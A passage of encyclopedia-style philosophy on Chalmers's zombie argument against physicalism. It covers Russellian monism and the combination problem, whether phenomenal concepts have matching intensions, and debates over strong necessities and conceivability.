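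A monist can accept the inference in step 3 because it starts from a list of fully understood quiddities, which nobody has. Similarly, someone who understood the pixel-by-pixel plans for several pictures could look at a screen and tell which plans it was not following, but looking at the screen would not have taught her that there were pixels. The known properties of molecules are also weak evidence, because those such as shape are only relatively intrinsic and therefore structural. Chalmers's argument against the type-C materialist, that structure implies only more structure, does not apply to quiddities. So the monist can consistently choose the a priori side of the dilemma, but she then relies on a connection that nobody can currently state, between experience and properties that perhaps nobody will ever understand.

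### Zombies with the same quiddities

Physicalists can plead ignorance too, since nobody knows all the physical truths. Defenders of the zombie argument answer that we know what type of truth they are, namely structural, and that no truth of this type implies anything about experience. Cutter, in *Against the Middle Ground*, argues that equally plausible general claims count against Russellian monism:

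- The experiences of some subjects, however they are related, never imply that a further subject exists.
- The intrinsic properties of a thing's parts, together with their relations, never imply that the whole is conscious.
- Truths that do not explicitly mention the sensation of yellow never imply that anyone has it.

To support the first claim, Cutter asks us to imagine an ordinary zombie and then "color in" its microscopic parts with any experiences we like. It still seems conceivable that the zombie as a whole feels nothing. If so, we can conceive of zombies that match us in structure and in the experiences of their particles, and a panpsychist who accepts CP has to admit that such zombies are possible.

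This is one form of the combination problem, the problem of how tiny experiences could add up to a person's experience. The American psychologist William James described it in 1890. He wrote that if someone packs a hundred feelings together, each remains "shut in its own skin". If a new feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and "one could never deduce the one from the others".

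Cutter's other two claims also apply to protophenomenal properties. We don't expect to deduce a brain's experience from the structure of its parts, or from their experiences if they have any, and he sees no reason why other information about the parts would work better. Electrons presumably do not have sensations of yellow, so the third claim implies that nobody could deduce such a sensation from their quiddities, whatever those are.

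The first claim is the strongest of the three, because it concerns experiences, which we know something about. The second generalises from known kinds of property to unknown ones. Torin Alter uses the case of Mary to defend a difference between quiddities and structure. She can learn every structural truth in her black-and-white room because colourless language can express them all, but perhaps it cannot express some truths about protophenomenal properties. If so, her ignorance of what red is like does not show that protophenomenal truths fail to imply what red is like. Cutter can reply that the gap between structure and experience also rests partly on intuition, so a monist who trusts that intuition needs a reason to distrust the intuition that there is a gap between quiddities and experience.

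Even if Cutter's or Speaks's argument succeeds, it does not help physicalists, because both arguments rely on CP. Anyone who accepts CP and rejects Russellian monism has to conclude from version four that physicalism is false.

Mendelow, in *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties*, tries to avoid the appeal to ignorance by reasoning only from Pereboom's definitions. An object's having an intrinsic property does not by itself require anything about objects other than itself and its parts. A sphere, for instance, could exist alone. So the intrinsic properties of particles could not by themselves guarantee that a larger thing, such as a person, has experiences. Many monists already say that the arrangement of the particles also matters. Mendelow also argues against combining intrinsic properties with arrangement, relying on the claim that structural and non-structural properties,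 as Pereboom defines them, necessitate very similar things. A monist who defines the structural/non-structural distinction differently may avoid both arguments.

### Replies to the combination problem

One reply is that our experiences may have parts we do not notice. A taste can seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. Similarly, the sensation of blue might consist of many quiddities that introspection fails to reveal. The encyclopedia calls this reply only partial, because it does not explain how quiddities combine to produce the sensation.

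In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici points out that every theory of mind has to explain some kinds of combination, such as how sights and sounds come together in a single experience. She suggests that we don't know key facts about how mental things combine. This makes the problem less embarrassing for panpsychists, but a dualist can accept the "curious physical law" that James allowed might produce a new feeling whenever a hundred feelings came together. A Russellian monist who accepts such a law makes a person's experience something over and above the quiddities, and must again explain how it could affect the body.

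Another option is panqualityism, which says that quiddities are qualities, such as colours, that can exist without anyone being aware of them, so there are no tiny subjects to combine. *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* argues that this view is much better placed than panpsychism to solve the combination problem. Chalmers objects that there could be "awareness zombies", who have all the qualities but are not aware of them.

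Many philosophers still regard the combination problem as serious and unsolved, so some have recently compared whole theories. Lee (2025), in *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, argues that Russellian panpsychism can be more attractive than physicalism even while the problem remains open. Lee's argument may be a good reason to prefer panpsychism to physicalism, but it does not answer a dualist who uses the problem against both.

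### Ghosts

Cutter also has an argument that does not depend on how experiences combine. It uses ghosts, which have experiences just like ours but no bodies or parts. If pain is identical to a certain arrangement of quiddities, nothing without parts could be in pain. But a ghost in pain seems conceivable, and therefore possible if CP is true and the terms involved have matching intensions.

A monist can avoid this by saying that an arrangement of quiddities grounds our pain but is not identical to it. A ghost's pain might then have a different ground, or none at all. Chalmers draws a similar distinction in reply to the objection that introspection ought to reveal the quiddities in our experience. He thinks introspection may reveal the nature of an experience without revealing what grounds it in a particular case.

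Cutter accepts that someone can know what a table is without knowing that a particular table is made of cherry wood. But he thinks that anyone who fully understands what a table is knows that nothing could be a table without having other properties that make it one. Similarly, if experience always depends on something more basic, anyone who fully understood its nature would know this. But we don't learn this from introspection. The monist can say that introspection reveals only part of the nature of experience, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two intensions of Q match.

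## Whether 'conscious' has a single intension

The third and fourth versions of the argument assume that Q's two intensions match. Chalmers defends this by extending Kripke's point about pain to experience in general, so that whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness. "Conscious" would then work like "square", which no discovery about our world would show to refer to some other shape.

Chalmers claims this for only one way of thinking about an experience. After Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she can think of her new experience as "the experience that red things usually cause", as "this experience", or in terms of what it is like. "The experience that red things usually cause" picks out different experiences at different worlds, and what "this experience" picks out depends on who is thinking and when. Chalmers calls a concept of what the experience is like a "pure" phenomenal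 concept, and he thinks its intensions match. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* defends this claim at greater length, but it starts from the premise that phenomenal concepts do not reduce to physical or functional ones, so it is unlikely to persuade a type-A materialist.

In John Perry's counterexample, a man once knew the smells of cinnamon and nutmeg, but his memory of both has faded. He can now conceive that they were the same smell. If each concept's primary and secondary intensions match, no world makes this true, so it is conceivable but not even primarily possible. Chalmers replies that the man no longer has pure concepts of the two smells and is instead thinking of "the smell I used to get from cinnamon", which picks out the smell of nutmeg at some worlds. This reply is reasonable, but it means the claim about matching covers fewer of our thoughts about experience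 than it first seems to.

### What introspection leaves open

Schroer, in *Do the primary and secondary intensions of phenomenal concepts coincide in all worlds?*, argues that they do not, starting from something Chalmers seems to accept. Chalmers treats it as an open question whether experiences are fundamental or consist of protophenomenal properties. Schroer's argument is roughly this:

1. Introspection does not reveal whether experiences are fundamental or derive from protophenomenal properties.
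2. If they are fundamental, they are simple.
3. If they derive from protophenomenal properties, they are complex and have those properties as parts.
4. So introspection does not reveal whether they are simple or complex.
5. So our phenomenal concepts leave open what exactly they refer to.
6. So the primary intension of such a concept picks out a simple property at some worlds and a complex one at others, while its secondary intension picks out the same property everywhere.

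Chalmers can reject step 3 by distinguishing an experience from its grounds. Someone can know what fragility is without knowing which molecular structure makes a particular vase fragile. Schroer answers that Chalmers has not explained this grounding relation, and that some popular accounts of it do not fit his view. Functionalists say that a structure grounds fragility by playing a certain role, but Chalmers denies that pain is a role. Pain would also have to be the same property whether its ground was simple or complex, and that difference is much bigger than any between molecular structures. Chalmers does need to explain grounding, but Schroer supports step 3 mainly by pointing to similarities between Chalmers's remarks and David Armstrong's theory of complex properties, which Chalmers need not accept.

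Schroer wants the conclusion to protect his own physicalist theory of phenomenal concepts. On this theory, someone who thinks about an experience of orange describes its hue as half "that" (a reddish element) and half "that" (a yellowish one), and each "that" could pick out different things in different worlds. The theory fails if phenomenal concepts must have matching intensions. The zombie argument depends less on the outcome than Schroer's theory does, because Chalmers can reword it to cover the case where Q's intensions differ.

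Even if the intensions match, physicalists can follow Polcyn and hold that the identity of pain with a brain state is a posteriori although its primary intension is true at every world. Joseph Levine looked for a parallel outside the mind, arguing that "water" refers to H2O directly, through a causal connection rather than a description such as "watery stuff". "Water is H2O" would then be necessary and a posteriori even though nothing contingent fixes what its terms refer to. Chalmers replied, as Polcyn reports, that the same kind of connection could have linked "water" to XYZ, so the sentence's primary intension is still false at some world. If Chalmers is right, Levine has not found a parallel, and physicalists have to argue that consciousness is a special case.

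### The comparison with "now"

Suppose a woman knows every objective fact about the history of the universe but has lost track of the time. It is 8 pm, but she can conceive that all those facts hold and it is not 8 pm now. Nobody concludes that God had to add a further fact to the world to make it 8 pm now. Perry and the philosopher Jenann Ismael used such cases to argue that the conceivability of zombies does not show that experience is a further fact either.

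Words like "now", "here" and "I" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Perry analysed Mary's new knowledge as indexical knowledge, about "this experience". Lycan (2007) says in *Stalnaker on zombies* that he, Stalnaker and many others reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new guise, and that they model this reply on Perry's work.

The objection concerns the step from primary to secondary possibility and, as Chalmers points out, does not challenge CP. "P, and it is not 8 pm now" is primarily possible because its primary intension is true at our own world with the center moved to another hour. But moving the center changes nothing in the world itself. If "conscious" works like "now", perhaps "P and not Q" is also primarily possible only because the center can move, which would not threaten physicalism.

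If Q's intensions match, the objection fails, because moving the center cannot change whether Q is true. For readers who doubt that they match, Chalmers strengthens P. He adds the "that's all" clause T and a set of indexical truths, I, such as "I am x" and "now is y", where x and y are descriptions that fit only one person and one time. The fourth version then becomes:

1. "PTI and not Q" is conceivable.
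2. If "PTI and not Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If "PTI and not Q" is primarily possible, then "PT and not Q" is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If "PT and not Q" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The indexical information I fixes the position of the center. So if the primary intension of PTI is true at a world and the primary intension of Q is false there, that world must differ from ours in some objective way, not just in where its center is. Chalmers notes an exception for perfectly symmetrical universes, where no description fits only one person, but he sees no reason to think ours is one.

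Premise 1 is as plausible as before. A woman who knows who she is and what time it is can still conceive that her neighbour is a zombie. But once the indexical information I includes the time, she can no longer conceive that PTI is true and it is not 8 pm.

An opponent can reply that I, the indexical information added to P, should include more. John Hawthorne suggested that phenomenal concepts might be indexicals of their own kind. If E is such a concept, meaning roughly "this experience", then I might include "E is brain state B". P implies that someone is in B, so P and I together imply that someone has E, and zombies are no longer conceivable.

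Chalmers answers that "this experience" is not the concept that matters. He imagines Jill offering to show Jack her favourite shape, which turns out to be a circle. Jack can think "her favourite shape is this shape" and also "this shape is a circle". The second thought is informative, so "this shape" and "circle" are different concepts. Likewise, Mary can think of her experience as "this experience" and then recognise what it is like, which is further knowledge. In reply, Perry accepts that there are two concepts here and calls what Mary sees "wow", but says that what she learns is that this experience is the experience of seeing red. Chalmers agrees that she learns this, but says the important discovery is that seeing red is the experience of seeing wow.

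His other argument considers what an outside observer could know. Suppose a man knows all the physical facts but does not know whether he is in Australia or the United States, because each country contains someone exactly like him in exactly similar surroundings. An observer with the same physical knowledge knows that one of them is in Australia and the other in the United States, and has nothing left to find out. A historian with complete physical knowledge can also say what time it was when someone lost track of it. But an observer who knows everything physical about Mary may be just as ignorant as she is of what seeing red will be like for her. Mary would not be helped by a map of the world with one arrow marked "you are here" and another, pointing to her own brain states, marked "this is here".

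This is good evidence that Mary's ignorance is not like ignorance of the time. Chalmers accepts that it doesn't refute every physicalist account of phenomenal concepts. A type-B materialist can say that Mary and the observer are both ignorant because they lack the right concept of the experience.

### Concepts that depend on whether physicalism is true

Hawthorne, David Braddon-Mitchell and Stalnaker independently proposed a different way for Q's intensions to differ. On their proposal, what "conscious" refers to depends on whether our world contains anything nonphysical of the right kind. Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, states it as two conditionals, both meant to be a priori:

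- If the actual world contains such nonphysical states, which Majeed calls "spooky states", words for experiences refer to them at every world.
- If it contains none, these words refer to whatever states play the right functional roles.

If the actual world contains spooky states, there could be a physical duplicate of it without them, so zombies are possible. If it contains none, any physical duplicate has states that play the right roles, so zombies are impossible. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which is true. It is therefore conceivable that zombies are possible, even if physicalism is true and zombies are impossible.

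Chalmers calls zombies "meta-conceivable" if it is conceivable that they are possible, and a physicalist can accept that they are meta-conceivable. Stalnaker's *What is it like to be a zombie?* (2002) is one source of this objection. Chalmers replied to him that the zombie argument's premise is that zombies are conceivable in the actual world.

Braddon-Mitchell replies that zombies seem conceivable only because people confuse the two claims. Torin Alter objects that such confusions usually disappear once someone points them out. People stop thinking they can imagine Hesperus without itself once they learn how this differs from imagining that Hesperus is not the last heavenly body visible in the morning. But zombies, he says, still seem conceivable after the distinction is clear. Majeed answers that Alter is only reporting his own intuition, which could be mistaken.

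Majeed also points out that the proposal makes some zombies conceivable. Suppose P is true, and I have spooky states but my neighbour does not. "Conscious" then refers to those states, so my neighbour is a zombie. But the proposal rules out a priori a case where P is true, there is nothing beyond the physical, and my neighbour is a zombie. Chalmers needs such a case to be conceivable, because he adds the "that's all" clause to P if Q's intensions differ. So the dispute is about whether the second conditional is a priori.

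Hawthorne supports it with a thought experiment. If an oracle told us that our world is purely physical, we would conclude that pain is physical, not that nobody has ever been in pain. Braddon-Mitchell adds that philosophers who give up dualism usually keep believing in experience and look for a physical account of it.

Alter argues in *On the Conditional Analysis of Phenomenal Concepts* (2007) that such evidence does not support the proposal. He and Chalmers agree that we would react to the oracle this way because we are more certain that we are conscious than we are of any theory of consciousness. But we know from experience that we are conscious, so the inference from "the world is purely physical" to "pain is physical" relies partly on experience and is not a priori.

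Majeed replies that the second conditional must be a priori if it is true, because it specifies what a word's primary intension picks out, and this doesn't depend on what our world is like. He adds that everyone in the debate accepts that experiences are physical if nothing nonphysical exists. But they accept this knowing that they have experiences. To find a primary intension, one must ask what follows from the description of a world alone, and a dualist can deny that a purely physical description implies that anyone is conscious. Majeed also says that only a survey could show whether most people's concept of experience fits the proposal. Even if it does, a physicalist who relies on the second conditional is close to being an analytic functionalist about purely physical worlds, and faces the same objections.

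### How much two-dimensional semantics the argument needs

Chalmers acknowledges that most of the premises would be meaningless if primary intensions made no sense. Scott Soames and George Bealer are among the best-known critics of the theory behind primary intensions. In *Contextual two-dimensionalism*, Speaks (2009) sets out several of Soames's objections, which concern names and belief reports.

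One objection is to the idea that "Aristotle" means something like "the actual teacher of Alexander", with "actual" added to make the description rigid. If history had gone differently, people might still have had beliefs about Aristotle, but on this account those beliefs would also have been about our world. That seems wrong, since those people need not have had any beliefs about our world.

Another objection is that when we report what people think or say, we don't seem to be reporting either intension. If we reported primary intensions, and you said "I am hungry", I could correctly report this by saying "You said that I am hungry". If we reported secondary intensions, anyone who believes that water is water would also count as believing that water is H2O.

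These are serious problems for a theory of what sentences mean, but Chalmers says the zombie argument needs only a rule that assigns each sentence a truth value at each world taken as actual, whether or not the result is part of the sentence's meaning. He says that Bealer's 2002 paper argues only against claims about meaning, and that Soames's book is mostly about reports of belief. Speaks also sees no serious objection to the claim that sentences have primary intensions, at least from those who accept a standard theory of indexicals. For him, the question is what these intensions can explain.

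The zombie argument does need primary intensions to explain why some necessary truths are not a priori. Speaks has an example that would undermine this explanation. In it, "α" names our world, "Kaplan2" names whoever wrote *Demonstratives* in α, and "Kripke2" names whoever wrote *Naming and Necessity* in α. "Kaplan2 is not Kripke2" seems to be a posteriori, since one has to find out who wrote the books. But the two names refer to the same two people whichever world a speaker is in, so the sentence seems to have a primary intension that is true in every world. It would then be a strong necessity unrelated to consciousness.

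The example works against the 1996 theory as Speaks interprets it, on which a primary intension depends on what a sentence would express if someone used it in another world. Chalmers now prefers to define primary intensions by what a speaker should conclude if a given world turns out to be actual. On that definition, the sentence is not a strong necessity on either reading of "α". If "α" means "the world I am in", it refers to whichever world turns out to be actual, and one person may have written both books in that world. If "α" is short for a complete description of our world, anyone who understands it can work out a priori that the books had different authors.

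## Whether some conceivable situations are impossible

A strong necessity is a truth that nobody can know a priori, although its primary intension is true at every possible world. Speaks's sentence about who wrote two books would have been an example unrelated to consciousness. Type-B materialists have good reason to look for such examples, because CP implies that there are none. One clear example would refute CP, and the link between brains and experience might then be another strong necessity.

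The table lists five of the more than a dozen candidates that Chalmers discusses in his 2009 paper. Any genuine example would refute CP−, but it would refute CP+ only if people could coherently imagine a situation in which the example was false.

| Proposed strong necessity | Forms of CP at risk |
|---|---|
| An omniscient being exists. | CP− and CP+ |
| Light weakens with the square of the distance from its source. | CP− and CP+ |
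| Some mathematical truth that no reasoning could reach | CP− only |
| If P, then water boils at 100 degrees. | CP− only |
| The substance with a certain quantum-mechanical structure is H2O. | CP− and CP+ |

### A necessary God and necessary laws

Some theists hold that God exists in every possible world but that nobody can establish this by reasoning alone. On their view, "an omniscient being exists" is necessary but not a priori. "Omniscient" doesn't seem to work like "water", whose reference depends on which world is actual. The sentence's two intensions therefore match, so its primary intension is also true at every world. A world without an omniscient being seems easy to imagine, so CP+ would fail along with CP−.

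Chalmers replies that if reasoning cannot establish that such a being exists, we should conclude that it exists contingently, if at all. A theist who wants a necessary God would do better to argue that a godless world is inconceivable. He adds that CP itself counts against a necessary God whose existence is not a priori. That won't persuade anyone unsure whether CP is true, but the arguments for such a God are at least as controversial as CP, so such a God is not a clear counterexample to it.

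Worlds with different laws of nature may also be conceivable but impossible. The intensity of light from a constant source falls with the square of the distance. Mendonça and Telles de Menezes cite the philosopher Alexander Bird, who considers a world where the exponent is 2.000001 instead of 2. Energy would not stay constant there, so the world would be much less like ours than it first seems, and Bird is not sure that it is possible. Yet physicists learned the exponent from experiments, and no a priori reasoning rules out a slightly different one.

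Sydney Shoemaker suggested that necessary laws of nature might be counterexamples to CP. Chalmers answers that Shoemaker's own view of laws does not conflict with CP. If laws are essential to properties, nothing that obeyed different laws would be mass, but another property, "schmass", could obey them. If our world turned out to be a schmass world, we should say that mass obeys those laws. So the primary intension of our law is false at the schmass world, as with water.

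A strong necessity would require that there are no schmass worlds and that every possible world has our fundamental properties and laws. Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this, since Shoemaker's arguments concern only what it takes for something to be mass.

### Why these examples would not rescue physicalism

Suppose God exists necessarily and CP is false for this reason. P then necessitates God's existence, because any truth necessitates whatever is true in every world. But nobody would conclude that God is physical. Philosophers ask whether P necessitates Q because they want to know whether experience is something over and above the physical, and such necessities do not settle that. A necessary law connecting brain states to experiences would not settle it either, since a dualist can accept such a law.

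Chalmers could therefore rely on a weaker principle: if "P and not Q" is conceivable, then either it is primarily possible or experience is distinct from the physical and connected to it only by a necessity of this kind. Leaving Russellian monism aside, physicalism is false in both cases. *Conceivability, Property Individuation, and Strong Necessities* separates two principles within CP that help explain this. The first concerns when two properties are distinct, and the second denies that distinct properties can be necessarily connected. A necessary law violates only the second, while a dualist mainly needs the first.

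Chalmers's main argument for CP is that there is only one space of possible worlds, which contains a world for every coherent hypothesis. If God existed necessarily, godless worlds would be impossible and that argument would fail, so the weaker fallback principle would need its own defence.

Sophie Allen is more optimistic. In *Powers and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, she argues that most physicalists who think properties are causal powers need not worry about the zombie argument, unless a rather implausible form of emergence is true, in which physical powers produce experience as something new. This is the case in which necessary laws are compatible with dualism, so much depends on how implausible it is.

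### Truths that reasoning might not reach

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. This may suggest that some mathematical truths are necessary but not a priori. Chalmers replies that a truth can be unprovable in one system and still be knowable. For example, the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, but we can plausibly know a priori that they are consistent.

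The continuum hypothesis is harder to deal with. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Chalmers doubts that it is definitely true or false, but he thinks that if it is, an ideal reasoner might be able to find out which. He counts the hypothesis among the most serious challenges to CP−. Like other mathematical cases, it does not threaten CP+.

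Vagueness raises a similar problem. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody could work out what it is. If they are right, "John is bald" follows necessarily, but not a priori, from the facts about his hair. Chalmers rejects this theory of vagueness, and even if it were true, it too would threaten only CP−.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker used a more ordinary example in 1999, arguing that physics does not entail a priori even that water boils at 100 degrees. If so, a priori reasoning cannot rule out P together with the claim that water does not boil at 100 degrees. Yet physicalists and dualists both think that the physical facts determine when water boils. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the gap between P and Q is not unique to consciousness.

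Chalmers and Frank Jackson replied that people need more than P to identify water. They considered PQTI, which adds all truths about experience to PTI. Someone who knew all this could work out which stuff in her surroundings looks and tastes like water, what it consists of and when it boils. A critic could refute them only by finding an ordinary truth that cannot be worked out even from PQTI. Such a truth would still not refute CP+, because nobody can positively imagine a "water-zombie" world, where all these facts hold but water does not boil at 100 degrees.

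Their reply is plausible, but it uses truths about experience in deriving ordinary truths about water. Joseph Levine later used this point to defend physicalism.

### Identities within physics

Kallestrup's proposed strong necessities within microphysics are identities. Let D be a quantum-mechanical description of the structure of H2O. "D is H2O" is a posteriori, because no conceptual connection links the quantum-mechanical terms to the chemical ones. But if both terms have matching intensions, the statement's primary intension is true at every world.

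Chalmers replies that the intensions of physical and chemical terms plausibly differ, as those of "mass" do. Even if D and "H2O" each pick out the substance by an essential property, these may be different properties, so that at some worlds a substance has one without the other. He suggests a world with different quantum-mechanical laws, where something with the structure D describes has quite different chemical properties. If that world turned out to be actual, we should say that D is not H2O.

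Kallestrup's objection is stronger against version three of the zombie argument than against version four, which does not assume that the intensions of P match.

In a 2013 symposium on Chalmers's work, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee looked for a strong necessity within consciousness itself. At any moment a person has a total experience, which includes more local ones, such as seeing a certain colour in one place. The total experience may be basic and the local ones derive from it, or the reverse, or neither may be basic. Lee argued that whichever of these views is true is necessarily true, but that none of them is a priori.

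Chalmers (2013), in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, replies that reasoning might settle the question. He tentatively suggests that our concept of a total experience is more basic than our concept of a local one, and that total experiences are themselves more basic than local ones. If he became convinced that reasoning could not settle it, he would say that both kinds of experience are possible.

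### One space of worlds, evaluated in two ways

Even if every proposed counterexample fails, CP might still be false, so Chalmers also offers a positive argument for CP, based on why philosophers need possible worlds.

Philosophers use possible worlds to describe what people believe, what sentences mean, and how people reason from suppositions. Chalmers argues that these uses require a world for every coherent hypothesis. Even if worlds with other laws of nature are impossible, a physicist who does not yet know the laws can compare rival hypotheses and work out what each would imply. To describe her reasoning, we need worlds where the false hypotheses are true. Likewise, a type-B materialist can follow a science-fiction story about zombies and judge which statements about it are correct.

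Both sides therefore have a use for a world that corresponds to each scenario. Chalmers calls these worlds "logically possible", and anyone who does not want to treat them as real can construct them from sets of sentences. He calls a sentence epistemically necessary if its primary intension is true at all these worlds, and subjunctively necessary if its secondary intension is true at all of them.

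Epistemic necessity, in this sense, corresponds to being a priori. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* describes a broader notion, on which a person's evidence can also rule out possibilities.) Kripke's examples are necessary only in the subjunctive sense, so one space of worlds is enough to explain them. Chalmers proposes that metaphysical necessity is subjunctive necessity over this space.

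He calls this view modal monism. Anyone who believes in strong necessities must be a modal dualist and add a second, smaller space of worlds that are "really" possible. Chalmers thinks nothing requires this second space. Claims that God or the laws of nature are necessary might seem to require it, but they are disputed theories, not data that an account of possibility must fit.

A modal dualist may say that we already understand what it means to ask how things really could have been, and that some conceivable situations might not be ways things could have been. Chalmers doubts that we have such a notion of possibility. He thinks everyday talk about possibility concerns either what is coherent or what the laws of nature allow, and that ordinary uses of a notion in between are hard to find. He interprets Kripke's examples as judgments about what would have been true if some conceivable situation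 had obtained.

He also asks how a modal dualist could know what is possible. If possibility does not depend on conceivability, there might be one possible world, or 37. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered in 2006 that we should presume a world is possible unless something explains why it is not, and that only a priori incoherence could explain this. Someone who accepted these principles could believe in a separate kind of possibility and still accept CP.

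In *Modal Objectivity*, Clarke-Doane considers the possibility that there may be many real kinds of necessity, and that the kind philosophers call metaphysical is not special. On this view, which fits neither side, zombies might be possible in one sense and impossible in another, and it would be a mistake to ask which sense is right.

### Goff on concepts that hide what they refer to

In *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, from the 2013 symposium, Philip Goff and David Papineau challenge the argument for a single space. They call a term "radically opaque" if it reveals nothing substantial about what it refers to. "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same Roman, may be examples. If so, "Cicero is Tully" is not a priori, but neither name comes with a description that could pick out someone else at another world, so there would be no world at which the sentence's primary intension is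 false.

Chalmers thinks something always fills this role. A speaker can at least think of Cicero as the person at the start of the chain of uses through which the name reached her. If the chains for "Cicero" and "Tully" turned out to lead back to different men, she should conclude that Cicero is not Tully.

Chalmers treats a harder case similarly. Someone sees two identical red dots, placed symmetrically, and wonders whether "that" is the same object as "that". No description distinguishes the dots, so he marks her two experiences at the center of the world, along with the person and the time. "That is that" is false at worlds where the two experiences have different causes.

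Goff and Papineau consider such exchanges inconclusive because there are no agreed rules for deciding how much information a term carries. Before arguing separately, they also point out that terms for experiences might be opaque even if no others are.

Goff accepts that possibility depends on conceivability but thinks this is compatible with two spaces of worlds. He calls a concept transparent if anyone who has it knows what it is for something to fall under it. "Euclidean sphere" is transparent, but "David's favourite shape" is not, even if spheres are David's favourite shape. Goff proposes that the metaphysically possible worlds are those we can conceive of using only transparent concepts. A million-sided object is possible because we know what having a million sides would involve. Water without H2O is conceivable only because we can have the concept of water without knowing what water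 is.

Goff defines the smaller space by what people can conceive when they know what they are conceiving of, which answers the complaint that it is an unexplained addition. A physicalist could then say that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both radically opaque, and that the identity of pain with C-fibre firing is a strong necessity.

Chalmers agrees that radically opaque terms would undermine his argument. If "pain" were opaque, describing a world in transparent terms might never settle whether anyone there was in pain, and "pain" would have no well-defined primary intension. But he thinks anyone with a phenomenal concept can know which experience it picks out. He again cites what Mary learns when she recognises what "this experience" is like.

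Goff agrees with Chalmers about phenomenal concepts, and Goff's own argument against physicalism relies on their being transparent. He has shown how there could be strong necessities without a mysterious second space of possible worlds, but a physicalist who wants to use his account must reject his view of experience.

The exchange also led Chalmers to correct his 2009 claim that the zombie argument works whether or not the intensions of Q match. He now says this was "a little quick", because the basic terms used to describe worlds, apart from words such as "I" and "now", must have matching intensions. Either terms for experience must meet this condition, or truths about experience must follow a priori from truths stated in terms that do. He thinks the condition is plausible, but a critic who denies that Q's intensions match has a stronger objection than Chalmers had allowed.

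### Papineau's father and birthplace

Papineau goes further than Goff and denies that possibility has anything to do with conceivability. His father was Owen Papineau, and he was born in Como. Many philosophers agree with Kripke that nobody could have had different parents, while everyone accepts that a person could have been born somewhere else. Yet we can conceive of Papineau having a different father just as easily as a different birthplace.

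Adding the facts about his actual father and birthplace does not create a difference between the two cases. "His father is Owen and is not Owen" and "his birthplace is Como and is not Como" are both contradictions. It may be inconceivable that he *could have had* a different father, but this claim already uses the notion of possibility that Chalmers is trying to explain. Papineau compares this to coining the word "metabolic" for facts about the workings of living bodies. It then becomes inconceivable that blood carries oxygen but that this is not metabolic, yet it does not follow that metabolism depends on what anyone can conceive.

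Papineau suggests that metaphysical possibility concerns the other ways the causal history of the world could have gone. If so, we have no reason to expect it to match conceivability, though he does not develop the suggestion into a full account. His example is also a problem for Goff, because a transparent concept of a person would have to include the person's parents but not the birthplace. Papineau suspects that only our prior beliefs about possibility would lead anyone to define the concept that way.

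Chalmers replies with a principle he calls MNM, for "modal/nonmodal". For every a posteriori truth of the form "necessarily S", there is a truth D that is not about possibility or necessity, such that "if D, then necessarily S" is a priori. Here D is the fact that Owen is Papineau's father. If Kripke is right about parents, anyone who understands what a person is can work out that if Owen is Papineau's father, this is necessarily so. The corresponding claim about birthplaces is not a priori. Chalmers imagines a language with the word "schmerson", for something that could not have had a different birthplace. He thinks this shows that the difference between parents and birthplaces lies in our concepts, not in a further kind of fact about the world.

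He concedes that neither kind of evaluation reduces to the other, so conceivability alone does not explain what it is for something to be necessary. But he holds that both use the same set of worlds. The first point is a real concession to Papineau, but it does not undermine CP, because CP is about which worlds there are rather than how to evaluate sentences at them.

However, MNM does not exclude the necessity that physicalists posit. "Pain is C-fibre firing" is not a claim about possibility, and we can know a priori that if it is true, it is necessarily true. To exclude this necessity, Chalmers has to rely on his further claims about transparent concepts and about which worlds there are.

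### Levine on identity

Levine (2013) uses this feature of identity to defend physicalism in *Modality, semantics, and consciousness*. He agrees with Chalmers that we should not believe in brute necessities, which nothing explains, but he thinks that identities do not require them. Once historians have enough evidence that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were one man, they need no further argument that he could not have been two, because it is a priori that everything is identical to itself. If scientists had enough evidence that pain is a brain state, the necessity of that identity would follow in the same way.

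Chalmers answers that this leaves the identity itself a mystery. If two properties are identical, neither could occur without the other, so his reasons for rejecting strong necessities apply to such identities too. He also thinks that every true identity must have an explanation that connects the two ways of thinking about the thing. Scientists can explain why H2O is the clear liquid in the lakes, but nobody seems able to explain in this way why a brain state is pain, as Levine himself has long emphasised. Chalmers accepts that someone might have reason to believe an identity before finding such an explanation. A physicalist can still deny that every true identity must have one.

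Levine also objects to Chalmers and Jackson's reply to Block and Stalnaker. The reply derived ordinary truths about water from PQTI, which includes all truths about experience. Dualists regard the truths about experience as fundamental, so for them the derivation supports the thesis that all truths follow a priori from the fundamental ones. Physicalists think that only the physical truths are fundamental, and Chalmers and Jackson did not derive the truths about water from those alone.

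Levine adds that a physicalist can explain why they needed Q. We identify water partly by how it looks and tastes, so our concepts of experience are among the basic concepts we use to define others. But a concept can be basic in our thinking without referring to a basic ingredient of nature.

Chalmers replies that P, T and I do entail every truth that does not depend on consciousness. Physicalists must therefore treat consciousness as the only exception, which is evidence against their view but does not disprove it. He also denies that basic concepts must be isolated from one another, since we can know a priori that anything red is coloured. Physicalists would still have to explain why concepts of experience have no such links to physical concepts. He thinks the relation between basic concepts and basic properties is too unclear for either side to rely on.

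Levine is increasingly inclined to reject physicalism, because he thinks a gap in nature best explains the gap in our understanding. He denies only that Chalmers can prove that physicalism is false from the conceivability of zombies.

### The charge of circularity

Philosophers have long suspected that the defence of CP assumes what it should prove, a charge Anthony Brueckner made in 2001. Polcyn, in *Conceivability, Possibility, and A Posteriori Necessity*, agrees that part of Chalmers's defence begs the question but thinks that Chalmers's key argument is a different one.

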